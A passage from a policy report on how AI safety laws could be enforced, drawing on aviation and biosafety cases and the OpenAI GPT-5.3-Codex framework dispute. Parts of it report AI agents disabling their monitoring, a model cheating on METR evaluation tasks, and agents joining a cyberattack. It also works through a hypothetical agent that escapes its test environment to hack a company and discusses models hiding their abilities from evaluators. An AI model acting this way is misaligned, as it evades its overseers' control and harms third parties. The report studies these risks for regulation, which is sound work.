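Some of the victims' families appealed, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against them on 31 March in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). It held that their challenge to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement, and that a video call in May 2025 had satisfied their right to confer with prosecutors about the second agreement. It also held that the law on victims' rights gave it no power to review whether the dismissal served the public. The court refused to rehear the case in May 2026 (Curley, 2026, *5th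 Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

The families' lawyer complained in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that the Fifth Circuit had called their challenge premature in 2023 and now said it came too late. His complaint is fair, because a lower court had already found that prosecutors violated the families' rights by negotiating the 2021 agreement without consulting them, yet the families never obtained a remedy. If prosecutors made a similar deal with an AI developer, the victims could probably express their views but would have little chance of changing the terms.

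### The $3.1 million penalty of September 2025

While O'Connor was considering the dismissal, the FAA (2025) proposed civil penalties of $3,139,319 against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It had found hundreds of breaches of the quality system at Boeing's factory in Washington state and at a supplier's factory in Kansas. Boeing had also presented two unairworthy aircraft for certification. Some of the penalties concerned the door plug and interference with safety officials' independence, a kind of misconduct the FAA had also alleged in 2020.

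The FAA said it had used its full legal authority. The violations occurred before Congress raised the maximum penalty per violation to $75,000, so a lower maximum probably applied. Even so, charging hundreds of violations separately should have produced a much larger total, which suggests that the FAA grouped many of them together. The number of violations an authority counts can therefore matter as much as the maximum penalty for each, and SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation.

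Boeing's 2021 criminal penalty was about 78 times as large as the $3.1 million in civil penalties that the FAA proposed. The criminal penalty was based on Boeing's gain, whereas the civil penalties depended on a fixed maximum for each violation. The gap does not reflect a difference in danger, since missing bolts and misleading reports can both kill people. Boeing had revenue of more than $66.5 billion in 2024, according to McGraw Hill's *FAA Seeks $3.1 Million in Fines from Boeing* (2025), so it took in $3.1 million about every 25 minutes.

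The FAA's power over production was a greater threat to Boeing than the proposed $3.1 million in penalties, a small fraction of the price of one 737 MAX. After the blowout, the FAA temporarily grounded the MAX 9 and limited Boeing to building 38 MAX aircraft a month, a cap that was still in place when it proposed the penalties, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes to Fine Boeing $3.1M Over Widespread Safety Violations* (2025).

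### Did protected reporting make flying safer?

The best evidence for protected reporting is the accident that led to it. In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain a few weeks earlier after a similar misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. NASA opened its reporting system in 1976 so that everyone else could learn from one crew's near miss.

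The overall safety record is consistent with this account but cannot prove it. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. But pilots also had better simulators, more reliable engines and automatic warnings about terrain and other aircraft, so the record does not show how much the reports contributed. The number of reports is not a good measure of safety either, because it rises when people become more willing to report.

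Reports also help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found that voluntary reports and FAA data had shown at least one close call a month between helicopters and airliners there since 2011. Protected reporting has probably made flying safer by exposing mistakes that officials would otherwise have missed, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

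Anonymity is harder to protect in AI than in aviation because AI has far fewer companies and workers. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands. If a Larkspur engineer reported that an unreleased model had switched off its monitoring, other people in the industry might guess the company, and her manager might guess her name. AI incidents are also less alike than aviation incidents, in which two pilots may misread the same chart.

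Sharing can still work among a few companies. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began the search that uncovered its own incidents. Near misses may also be more common than the few public incidents suggest, since California's complaint cites more than 80 losses of control. A reporting scheme that accepted minor events would give researchers much more to compare than SB 53's four narrow categories do.

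The FAA's conditions for companies would also distinguish fairly well between the incidents of 2026. Within three days of finding the cases, Anthropic told the victims it could reach, so it might have qualified if the breaches were inadvertent and it fixed the cause. OpenAI would have struggled to qualify in the Hugging Face case, because Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI discovered its agents' role. It would also have struggled in the Australian health portal case, because it waited at least 29 days to notify the agency.

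Legislators have a stronger case for protecting employees who report their own mistakes than for protecting companies that do. An engineer who fears losing her job may stay silent, and the public loses little by not punishing her for an honest mistake. A company that can escape every penalty by reporting promptly may spend too little on prevention, and because there are so few developers, one company's carelessness could account for much of the danger. A sensible scheme would waive or reduce the penalty for an inadvertent breach that the company reports promptly, but still let the authority order the company to stop testing until it had fixed the cause.

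## How are violations charged in biosafety?

American laboratories that work with dangerous germs answer to several safety regulators, whereas nuclear power and aviation each have one main regulator. Two sets of federal rules matter most. The select agent regulations cover listed pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin, that could severely threaten people, animals or crops. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines cover work with genetically engineered material. NIH is the main federal funder of medical research and enforces its guidelines mainly through its grants.

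| | Select agent regulations | NIH guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Possessing, using or transferring a listed pathogen or toxin | Research with recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA |
| Who must obey | Everyone in the United States, whoever pays for the work | Institutions that receive NIH money for such research, even in their privately funded projects |
| Who checks | Federal inspectors | Mainly the institution's own biosafety committee |
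| Consequences of a breach | Loss of registration, civil penalties, prison | Loss of funding, or a requirement to get NIH's approval in advance |

### Registration, inspection and penalties

A laboratory has to register with the Federal Select Agent Program before it can hold a select agent. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the program. The FBI checks the records of everyone who wants access, and inspectors may arrive unannounced. If they find serious problems, the laboratory can agree to a monitored correction plan. Otherwise it must fix the problems within 30 days or risk losing its registration.

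The program refers serious cases to the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) or to investigators at the Department of Agriculture, rather than setting fines itself, and it tells the FBI about possible crimes. In 2002 Congress capped civil penalties at $250,000 per violation for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation. Yearly inflation adjustments should by now have raised those limits to about $435,000 and $870,000. The White House budget office's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* called off that year's increase. Knowingly possessing a select agent without the required registration carries up to five years in prison.

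Penalties are rare. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program oversaw 230 organisations and carried out 196 inspections, but it suspended or revoked no registrations. It referred one organisation to the Department of Agriculture's investigators, over inventory and records, and none to the HHS inspector general. It also notified the FBI of 14 security matters. Nine of these were reported losses of an agent or toxin. One was later found, and the other eight resulted from record-keeping problems.

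The program reports that select agent work in regulated laboratories has killed no laboratory workers and made no one in the general public ill since 2003. That is a good record, but it covers only registered laboratories and leaves out workers who were infected and recovered.

### Texas A&M and the unreported infection

One such worker, a researcher at Texas A&M University, climbed into a chamber in February 2006 to disinfect it after an experiment that exposed mice to the bacterium *Brucella*. She was sick at home for several weeks before her own doctor diagnosed the infection, according to the Dallas Morning News (2007). Three of her colleagues were exposed to the pathogen that causes Q fever.

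Federal rules gave Texas A&M seven days from discovery to report infections, and it missed the deadline. *Federal Agencies Investigate Bioweapons Exposure at Texas A&M*, in Diverse: Issues In Higher Education, reported that the watchdog group the Sunshine Project came across the infections while looking into universities that wanted to host a new federal biodefense laboratory. The CDC then investigated and suspended the university's select agent work in 2007.

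In February 2008 Texas A&M agreed to pay $1 million, at the time the largest fine for breaking the select agent rules. *Select Agents and Toxins*, the HHS inspector general's list of settlements, describes 13 kinds of alleged failure, including running experiments without approval, giving researchers access before the CDC had cleared them, and failing to investigate signs of infection in three workers. Several allegations concerned the university's Responsible Official, the employee with a legal duty to see that the laboratory complies. Investigators could prove most of this from the university's own records, without showing how close any experiment had come to a disaster.

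Texas A&M and the inspector general's office disagreed about how many violations there had been. A spokesman for the inspector general counted "over a dozen", each carrying a penalty of up to $500,000, according to CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses*. One violation for each of the 13 kinds of failure would have allowed a penalty of $6.5 million. The settlement did not resolve the count. The university formally denied liability, but when asked whether it acknowledged the breaches, it answered "Essentially, yes", according to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*.

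The suspension probably hurt the university more than the fine. It had lasted seven months when the university agreed to pay, and *A&M to Pay $1 Million for Safety Failures at Biodefense Labs* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2008) reported that the university hoped the payment would help end the suspension.

Later penalties were much smaller. The five settlements that HHS OIG lists for 2009 to 2011 ranged from $25,000 to $110,000. A Wisconsin university paid $40,000 for running restricted experiments without approval, although it had reported itself and cooperated fully. The Federal Aviation Administration might have charged nothing for an honest mistake disclosed in this way. A Missouri company paid the $110,000 after making three unauthorised transfers and giving the CDC documents indicating that two of them had not yet happened, even though it already had the agents.

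### Thomas Butler and the missing plague

On 13 January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. FBI agents arrived within hours. Butler eventually told them he had accidentally destroyed the vials. Four days before he reported the loss, the university had written to warn him of a further investigation into his contracts with drug companies.

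A grand jury first indicted him on 15 counts, 14 of them related to plague. In August prosecutors added 54 counts about money. Two drug companies had paid the university for clinical trials that Butler ran, while paying him a matching share under separate contracts that the university apparently knew nothing about. He had also allegedly hidden contracts with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The Fifth Circuit's *United States of America versus Thomas Campbell Butler, MD* (2005) gives the jury's verdicts:

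| Charges | Guilty | Not guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and payments | 44 | 10 |
| Shipping and transporting plague | 3 | 9 |
| Lying to the FBI | 0 | 2 |
| Tax | 0 | 1 |

The three plague convictions concerned a shipment to Tanzania, not the missing vials. Butler had sent the shipment without an export licence and labelled it "laboratory materials". The judge sentenced him to two years in prison, reduced from a possible nine, according to the journalist David Malakoff. The Fifth Circuit upheld the convictions.

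Butler argued that he had not broken the export rules wilfully. Prosecutors answered with evidence that he had correctly shipped infectious substances and other dangerous goods more than 30 times, and that he kept a document in his office explaining that plague exports needed a permit. They also used internal university policies to show that he meant to defraud the university. The judge told the jurors that breaking a university policy was not a crime, but they could consider it when deciding what Butler had intended. A prosecutor might use an AI developer's safety framework in the same way, even if departing from the framework was not itself an offence.

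Many scientists thought the government had gone too far in prosecuting Butler. The presidents of the National Academy of Sciences and the Institute of Medicine warned in 2003 that the case could discourage researchers from working on defenses against bioterrorism. Their concern was reasonable, since Butler had reported the missing vials himself and the investigation grew to cover five years of his finances.

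### The laboratory in Reedley

Jia Bei Zhu ran a company in Fresno, California, that sold more than a million COVID-19 tests for nearly $4 million. The company had imported faulty tests from China and told customers the tests were American-made and authorised by the FDA. A customer sued in 2022 and obtained a court-ordered inspection, which found refrigerators holding pathogens and toxins in juice and soda containers, and an unsealed room for laboratory animals. This account comes from *Guilty Verdict for California Biolab Operator*, by the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of California.

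Zhu moved the business to the nearby town of Reedley and renamed it. There a city code enforcement officer, Jesalyn Harper, noticed a bad smell and a garden hose sticking out of a warehouse that was supposed to be vacant. Inside she found about 1,000 mice, vials labelled "HIV" and "Malaria", and a refrigerator labelled "Ebola". The CDC identified at least 20 potentially infectious agents, but nobody tested the vials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *She uncovered a terrifying lab hidden in California* (2026). Federal inspectors visit laboratories that have registered or applied to register, so an unregistered one can operate for years without a federal inspection.

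In May 2026 a jury found Zhu guilty on all 12 counts: nine of wire fraud or conspiracy to commit it, two of distributing adulterated and misbranded medical devices, and one of lying to the FDA about who he was. None of the counts concerned the pathogens. In October his lawyers asked for a new trial. The court scheduled a hearing on that motion for 16 November and his sentencing for 14 December 2026, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026).

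A charge over the pathogens would have been hard to prove. HIV and the malaria parasite are not select agents, so a private laboratory can hold them without registering. Ebola virus is a select agent, but a label on a refrigerator does not prove that the virus was inside. The FDA, CDC and FBI also concluded that the germs were left over from a failed attempt to make COVID tests and posed no risk to humans. Even if a test had found Ebola, a charge of possessing it without registration would have carried at most five years in prison, while each of Zhu's fraud counts carries up to 20.

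### Charging the breach that is easiest to prove

Although the public feared germs in both criminal cases, the juries convicted mostly on charges about money. Prosecutors had good reasons to bring such charges. Jurors can understand evidence like contracts, invoices and shipping labels, and fraud law doesn't require an expert to say how likely an outbreak was. The fraud could also be dangerous, since someone with COVID who got a negative result from one of Zhu's tests may have gone on to infect other people.

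But a fraud conviction settles few questions about safety. Zhu's trial did not decide what a private laboratory may store, and Butler's left unclear what had happened to the 30 vials. Other laboratories also can't learn from such a case what they should change. AI prosecutions could easily have the same problems. If one of Larkspur's agents broke into a hospital's computers, the attorney general might be able to prove only that the company's advertising made a false claim. Larkspur could then correct the advertisement and continue testing as before. California runs some of this risk by using general business and nuisance law against OpenAI, although the injunction it seeks is aimed at the testing itself.

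The Texas A&M case is a better model. Most of the alleged breaches there were also simple to prove, but each was a failure to take a precaution against infection or theft. Charges will always have to be provable, but legislators can write simple duties closely tied to the danger, such as getting approval before a risky experiment and reporting an exposure within seven days.

### Privately funded research and the 2025 order

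A company that takes no federal money and works only with unlisted pathogens falls outside both sets of rules, though workplace safety law and any state and local rules still apply. A local ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, requires private laboratories to follow the NIH guidelines, but most places have no such rule. After the Reedley case, a US House committee called unlicensed and unknown laboratories a "profound threat", and the Los Angeles Times' *Reedley biolab operator convicted* (2026) described a national debate about the lack of laws for small independent laboratories.

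On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible, until officials wrote a new oversight policy. It also ended funding for such work in countries of concern, such as China and Iran. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

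The order also directed agencies to state in each life-science grant that compliance with its terms is material to the government's decision to pay. This makes it easier to sue under the False Claims Act, which punishes people who knowingly obtain federal money through false claims. Suppose a university accepts a $2 million grant while hiding a banned experiment. The government could seek up to three times its loss, or $6 million if a court counted the whole grant as the loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. An employee who knew about the experiment could also bring the case and keep a share of any money recovered.

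None of this applies to laboratories without federal funding. For them, the order only told officials to draft a strategy within 180 days and propose legislation to fill any gaps in their powers. The replacement policy for funded research was due within 120 days, but had not been issued when the deadline passed in September 2025. In the meantime, NIH had told institutions to review their own projects for research that met the order's broad definition. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also relied on funding. It proposed requiring federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and enforcing this rather than relying on voluntary statements.

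### Lists of agents and measures of capability

A list makes a charge much simpler to prove. Once a laboratory test shows that a vial contains anthrax, the prosecutor does not have to prove that anthrax is dangerous, because regulators settled that when they listed it. Regulators can also change the list. In January 2025 they removed its three *Brucella* species, so an infection like the one at Texas A&M would no longer break the select agent rules.

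A list leaves out whatever its drafters did not foresee. The virus that causes COVID-19 is not on the list, for instance, though certain hybrids of that virus and the original SARS virus are. This problem would be worse for AI regulators, because a model's name, unlike a bacterium's, reveals very little about what it can do, and the developer can give the model new abilities with more training or better tools. An AI rule aimed at dangerous abilities therefore has to be based on measurements of those abilities.

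Biosafety rules also use a measured threshold in a narrow case. Scientists need advance approval to make DNA carrying the genes for a listed toxin that can kill vertebrates at a dose below 100 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. The threshold works because toxicologists have a standard way to measure a lethal dose, while nobody has an equally settled measure of how well an AI model can break into a computer network.

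The 2025 order's definition of dangerous research is closer to the AI problem. It covers work that could have "significant societal consequences" and that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily. A scientist and an inspector could honestly disagree about whether a planned experiment fits the definition, so a prosecutor would have trouble proving that the scientist knowingly broke the rule.

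AI legislators could instead list restricted activities, as biosafety rules list restricted experiments. They might require a developer to get approval before turning off a model's safeguards against hacking and running it on a network with any route to the internet. An enforcer could check both conditions from the developer's configuration records without measuring the model's skill. The list would need frequent revision, as the list of pathogens does, and it would cover some harmless tests of weak models unless it also set a threshold for computing power.

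## What evidence proves that a developer broke a rule?

A prosecutor who accuses an AI developer of breaking its own safety framework needs several kinds of evidence. The prosecutor has to show that the developer made a binding commitment, that the model met the condition that triggers it, that the commitment required a particular safeguard, and that the safeguard was missing on a date when the commitment applied.

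Suppose Larkspur promises in its framework that an outside team will check the containment of any model with "high" hacking ability before staff start using it. The table shows how the state could prove that Larkspur broke this promise and how Larkspur might respond.

| What the state must show | Evidence that could prove it | Larkspur's possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| A binding commitment | A dated copy of the framework and a record of later changes | The sentence described a usual practice and promised nothing |
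| A trigger | The test scores, the report to managers and the evaluator who ran the tests | The scores suggested high ability but did not establish it |
| A required safeguard | The framework's wording, earlier cases in which Larkspur applied it and the employee who drafted it | The check applies only to models that can also work unsupervised |
| The safeguard's absence | The lack of any approval or invoice from an outside team, and the engineer who gave staff access | An internal team carried out an equivalent check |
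| The date | Access logs that show when staff began using the model | Staff used the model only before the promise took effect |

Small doubts about each of five elements add up. If the evidence made each element 80 per cent likely and the doubts were unrelated, the chance that all five were true would be about 33 per cent. The state could still win a civil case, because each element on its own is more likely true than not, but a prosecutor has good reason to choose a charge with few disputed elements.

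### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 over the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had treated the model as a High cybersecurity risk. The group alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions), and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied.

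The disputed wording comes from a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). One column describes the dangers at each level of capability, and the next lists the safeguards. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection against a misaligned model "for large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. According to the dangers column, however, a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine the company's handling of every other risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which means carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

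OpenAI reads the two columns together. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models with both abilities. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The column's heading gives this reading some support by describing the safeguards as "risk-specific".

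Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher's account for the Midas Project, reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz came to the same conclusion. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

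Another part of the framework supports the critics. Before a deployment, OpenAI's staff compile a Safeguards Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The framework lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims that staff can make to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. A lack of autonomy therefore seems to be a claim that staff should support in the report with evidence the committee can check. Under OpenAI's reading, the company would not have to make that case at all if it believed the model lacked autonomy.

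Even if a court preferred the critics' reading, the state would have to prove the other elements:

- **Commitment.** It is unclear which document was legally binding in February. The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May identifies itself as the company's framework under SB 53. If OpenAI argued that the Preparedness Framework never had that status, it would have to produce another compliant document from before the release. Otherwise it would face a charge of failing to publish one.
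- **Trigger.** Sam Altman wrote that the model "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, as Fortune (2026) reported. The system card was more cautious. The model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests, but the company considered that necessary and not sufficient. It treated the model as High because it could not rule the level out.
- **Absence.** OpenAI supplied useful evidence itself. It admitted that its monitoring of internal use worked only after the fact and would not have been adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. The state would still need the Safety Advisory Group's records, which the framework requires OpenAI to keep, to learn whether a report existed and relied on other protections.
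- **Date.** The clause concerns large-scale use inside the company, so the public release on 5 February does not settle when a breach began. The state would need to know how many employees used the model and from when. The framework does not define "large-scale", and use before SB 53 took effect on 1 January could not violate it.

By early December 2026, Bonta had brought no reported charge over GPT-5.3-Codex, and no court had decided whose reading of the rule was right. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, but they also hesitate to penalize a company that had no fair notice of a rule. OpenAI wrote this rule, so it would have a weak argument that it lacked notice. A judge would probably want to see how OpenAI had applied the rule before the dispute.

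If the Safety Advisory Group never received a misalignment report, I expect the state would base its case on that omission, because it would then not have to prove how safe the model was.

In September the Midas Project made a further allegation based on public documents. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets out three risk tiers for each of three categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and loss of control. It sets none for the fourth, harmful manipulation. OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. Anyone can check this in the system cards. It is harder to prove that OpenAI had committed to publishing tiers, because the framework provides for them only "where appropriate and practicable" and calls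 most of those for loss of control exploratory. But SB 53 requires a large developer to summarize the risk assessments it makes under its framework. The state could ask OpenAI whether it had assessed loss of control for these models. If it had, it should have published a summary. If it had not, it would have to explain why its framework allowed the omission.

### Why a capability trigger is hard to prove

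A breach of a numerical limit is easier to prove than a breach of a limit described in words. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, Gallagher writes. SB 53 had not yet taken effect, but under a law like it a prosecutor would have needed little more than the score and the release date. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model, which is a dispute about the framework's wording rather than the score. A later xAI model scored 49 per cent, so a precise limit may also encourage a company to aim just below it.

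OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity has no such number. It includes models that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), Calvin and the Midas Project's founder argued after the July attack that an internal model appeared to have reached this level.

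On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model met the Critical threshold. This would be strong evidence about Astra in September, but it would not prove what another model, or an earlier version of Astra, could do in July. Because a model can have an ability before anyone measures it, the state would have to retest the July version or find internal results that had already shown the ability.

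Developers also have a reason to decide that a model has not reached a threshold. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, described "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. The pressure alone would not prove that a judgment was biased, but a prosecutor could compare the final decision with earlier drafts and with the evaluators' views.

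Long-range autonomy is even harder to measure. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test or threshold for it and relied on substitutes. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, measures something related called a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. *The perilous state of frontier AI* recounts that in June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, but the model cheated on tasks. Depending on how METR scored the cheating, the horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, and METR considered none of these figures robust.

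How a court could use this range depends on what the developer promised. Suppose Larkspur's framework required extra safeguards at a horizon of 8 hours, and its model produced the same three figures. All three exceed 8 hours, so the state could argue that the choice of scoring method made no difference. If the trigger were 40 hours, two of the three figures would exceed it, but the judge could not rely on that majority, because all three come from scoring the same attempts in different ways. The judge would have to decide whether a task completed by cheating shows the ability that the framework was meant to catch. If the trigger were 300 hours, even the highest figure would not settle whether the model had reached it.

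Larkspur could also ask the judge to exclude all three figures. California judges can exclude expert opinion based on speculation, and the evaluator's doubts would support the request. If the judge admitted the figures but couldn't choose between them, Larkspur would normally win, because the state has the burden of proof.

The result changes if the framework requires safeguards unless tests can rule out the dangerous ability. With a trigger of 40 hours, a range from 11.3 to more than 270 hours would then help prove the breach, because Larkspur could not show that its model was below the trigger. OpenAI already followed this approach when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. A legislature could make it compulsory for the most serious risks. However, developers would then have to put safeguards on some models that did not need them, and this would happen more often if tests kept falling behind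 the models' abilities.

This approach is particularly important for loss of control. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, a model is placed in the middle tier partly because it can evade detection across a variety of tests. A model with that ability might hide it from the evaluator, so a low score is weak evidence that the model belongs in the bottom tier.

### Missing models, missing logs and disagreeing experts

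A developer may have changed or retired a model long before trial. An expert who wants to repeat a test needs the same version of the model, with the same tools and settings, because these affect the score. For example, testers spent 3,526 hours attacking a filter that OpenAI used with GPT-5.3-Codex to block dangerous hacking requests, but they worked with earlier models, and OpenAI changed the filter's settings a few times during the testing. The company thought the newer model would probably not change the results much, but a lawyer could still ask which combination of model and filter settings the testers had used.

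Later tests can also mislead a court. OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, because better tools may later reveal more. If an expert found long-range autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex in 2027, that would not prove that a competent evaluator could have found it in February 2026. The finding would matter much more if the company's promise depended on what the model could do than if it depended on what the company had determined.

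Logs may have gaps. OpenAI's monitoring covered internal use of its Codex models through standard tools, so employees who used unusual setups may have left less evidence. And because OpenAI's internal agents have been able to disable monitoring, missing entries might not be evidence that a person deleted anything.

Trade secret law gives developers only limited protection against having to disclose evidence. In California, the owner of a trade secret has a privilege to withhold it, unless doing so would tend to conceal fraud or cause injustice. A judge can also restrict access to lawyers and approved experts and keep the material out of the public file. These restrictions take time to arrange and prevent outside researchers from checking an expert's work.

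Expert disagreement is more serious, because the field has few agreed methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that methods for evaluating severe risks, metrics for loss of control and a system of certified assessors do not yet exist. Developers' own promises can make the problem worse if they are loosely worded. A High safeguard in OpenAI's framework has to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so two experts could agree on every fact about a safeguard and still disagree about whether it was sufficient. The 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called this standard "super vague".

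In a negligence case, a court would compare the developer's conduct with a standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful company would have done. AI developers have no agreed standard. The California Legislature wrote in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but it did not make such care a duty with a penalty. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could supply a standard, but a court would have to ask whether the companies had set it at a level that suited them.

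### Is it a defense that every laboratory has the same problem?

OpenAI has responded to California's lawsuit partly by saying that every major laboratory has identified the same challenge. That argument would be a poor defense to a charge that OpenAI broke its own framework, because another company's conduct doesn't change what OpenAI promised. The argument matters more to negligence claims, such as the two in Florida's complaint.

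The leading American case against this defense is *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision against the owners of tugboats that lacked working radios. Other tugs on the same route had heard the weather forecast by radio and taken shelter. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

The owners lost because storms were dangerous, a radio was available and cost little, and the evidence showed that a forecast would have kept the tugs in port. To use the case against an AI developer, a state would need to identify a precaution that met the same tests. Monitoring that blocks an agent's actions as they happen is one candidate. The state could call engineers from another laboratory to testify about when they installed such monitoring and what it cost. It could also have an expert run the monitoring on the records of the incident to see whether it would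 have stopped the agents.

If no such precaution existed, the developer would have a stronger defense. It could show that competitors with good staff and ample money had tried to contain similar agents and failed. That would not fully excuse it, because the state could reply that a careful company would have postponed the test. The two sides would then argue about the benefits of running the test at that time.

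Courts treat doctors more generously, usually judging them by the customary practice of their profession. It would be hard to justify treating AI developers the same way. Doctors have licences, long training and a large body of shared practice, while a handful of competing companies set the customs of frontier AI.

Under California's rules of evidence, the state also generally cannot prove negligence by showing that a company took new precautions after an accident, since companies might otherwise delay repairs. OpenAI's stronger isolation of its test systems after July would therefore be poor evidence that the old isolation was careless. Messages from before July in which employees asked for better isolation would be much more useful.

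### Records, presumptions, clearer promises and independent experts

A duty to keep records would help the state prove almost every element of a violation. SB 53's five-year retention rule for redacted documents does not cover the models, test results or access logs that would show whether a developer followed its framework. California courts generally do not punish a company for losing electronic records through the routine, good-faith operation of its systems before it could foresee a lawsuit. If Larkspur routinely deletes its test logs before anyone complains, the state may have no remedy for the loss.

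Legislators could require a developer to keep each version of a model that it deploys, including internally, along with the test settings, full results, approvals and the dates staff gained access. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes, which costs roughly $100 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Keeping full transcripts would cost more, and stored models could be stolen, so the duty should have a time limit and security requirements. Some of these records may already exist. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release.

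If the penalty for losing records is small, a company with bad results might prefer to pay it. To discourage this, the law could presume that a missing record would have supported the state's case. *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970) is a useful California precedent. A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign legally required when there is no lifeguard, and nobody saw what happened. The state's supreme court made the motel prove that its violation had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness.

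AI monitoring can likewise both stop an agent and record what it did. If Larkspur had to log its containment checks but could not produce a log, a court could presume that it had skipped them. Larkspur could rebut the presumption with an invoice or testimony from the person who did the work. The presumption should cover only records that the law named in advance, and it should not apply in a criminal case, where the prosecution has to prove guilt. Without those limits, a company could lose a case because of an ordinary computer failure.

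Clearer wording would prevent some disputes. OpenAI could have required a misalignment report before more than 100 employees used any model it treated as High in cybersecurity, "whether or not the model has long-range autonomy". The state could then prove a breach with the model's cybersecurity designation, the access log and the date of the report. Companies are unlikely to volunteer such wording if a vague promise carries less legal risk, so legislators or regulators would have to demand it. METR (2025) has published a template framework with sample language, drawn mainly from the EU's code of practice. If several developers used the same clause, one court's interpretation of it would guide them all.

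If a dispute remains technical, California judges can appoint their own expert instead of relying only on experts the two sides pay. The expert could examine a preserved model under a confidentiality order, repeat the disputed test and report how much the result depended on the scoring. An independent expert would be hard to find, because many people with the right skills work for AI developers or for evaluators that have agreements with them. A judge could require candidates to disclose those ties and could appoint two experts with different backgrounds. An expert report would help answer questions such as whether a model had long-range autonomy, but the judge would still have to decide whether OpenAI's framework made that question relevant.

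## How is intent shown when an AI system carried out the act?

The state can penalize a late report under SB 53 without proving intent. Many other charges depend on a state of mind. Hacking is the clearest case, because computer-crime laws generally punish people who break in on purpose. If an AI agent broke in, a court has to ask what the company's employees knew, what knowledge the law attributes to the company, and whether anything in the model counts as intent.

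Suppose Larkspur tests an agent's hacking skills on 4 May. The agent leaves the test environment, enters a shipping company's computers and copies files that might help it pass the test. No employee told it to leave, and nobody at Larkspur learns of the break-in until 9 May. But three employees each knew a relevant fact beforehand and didn't share it with the other two. A network engineer knew that one route to the internet was still open, an evaluator knew that the agent had tried to leave in earlier tests, and the test manager knew that staff had switched off the model's safeguards against hacking.

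### From the employees' knowledge to the company's

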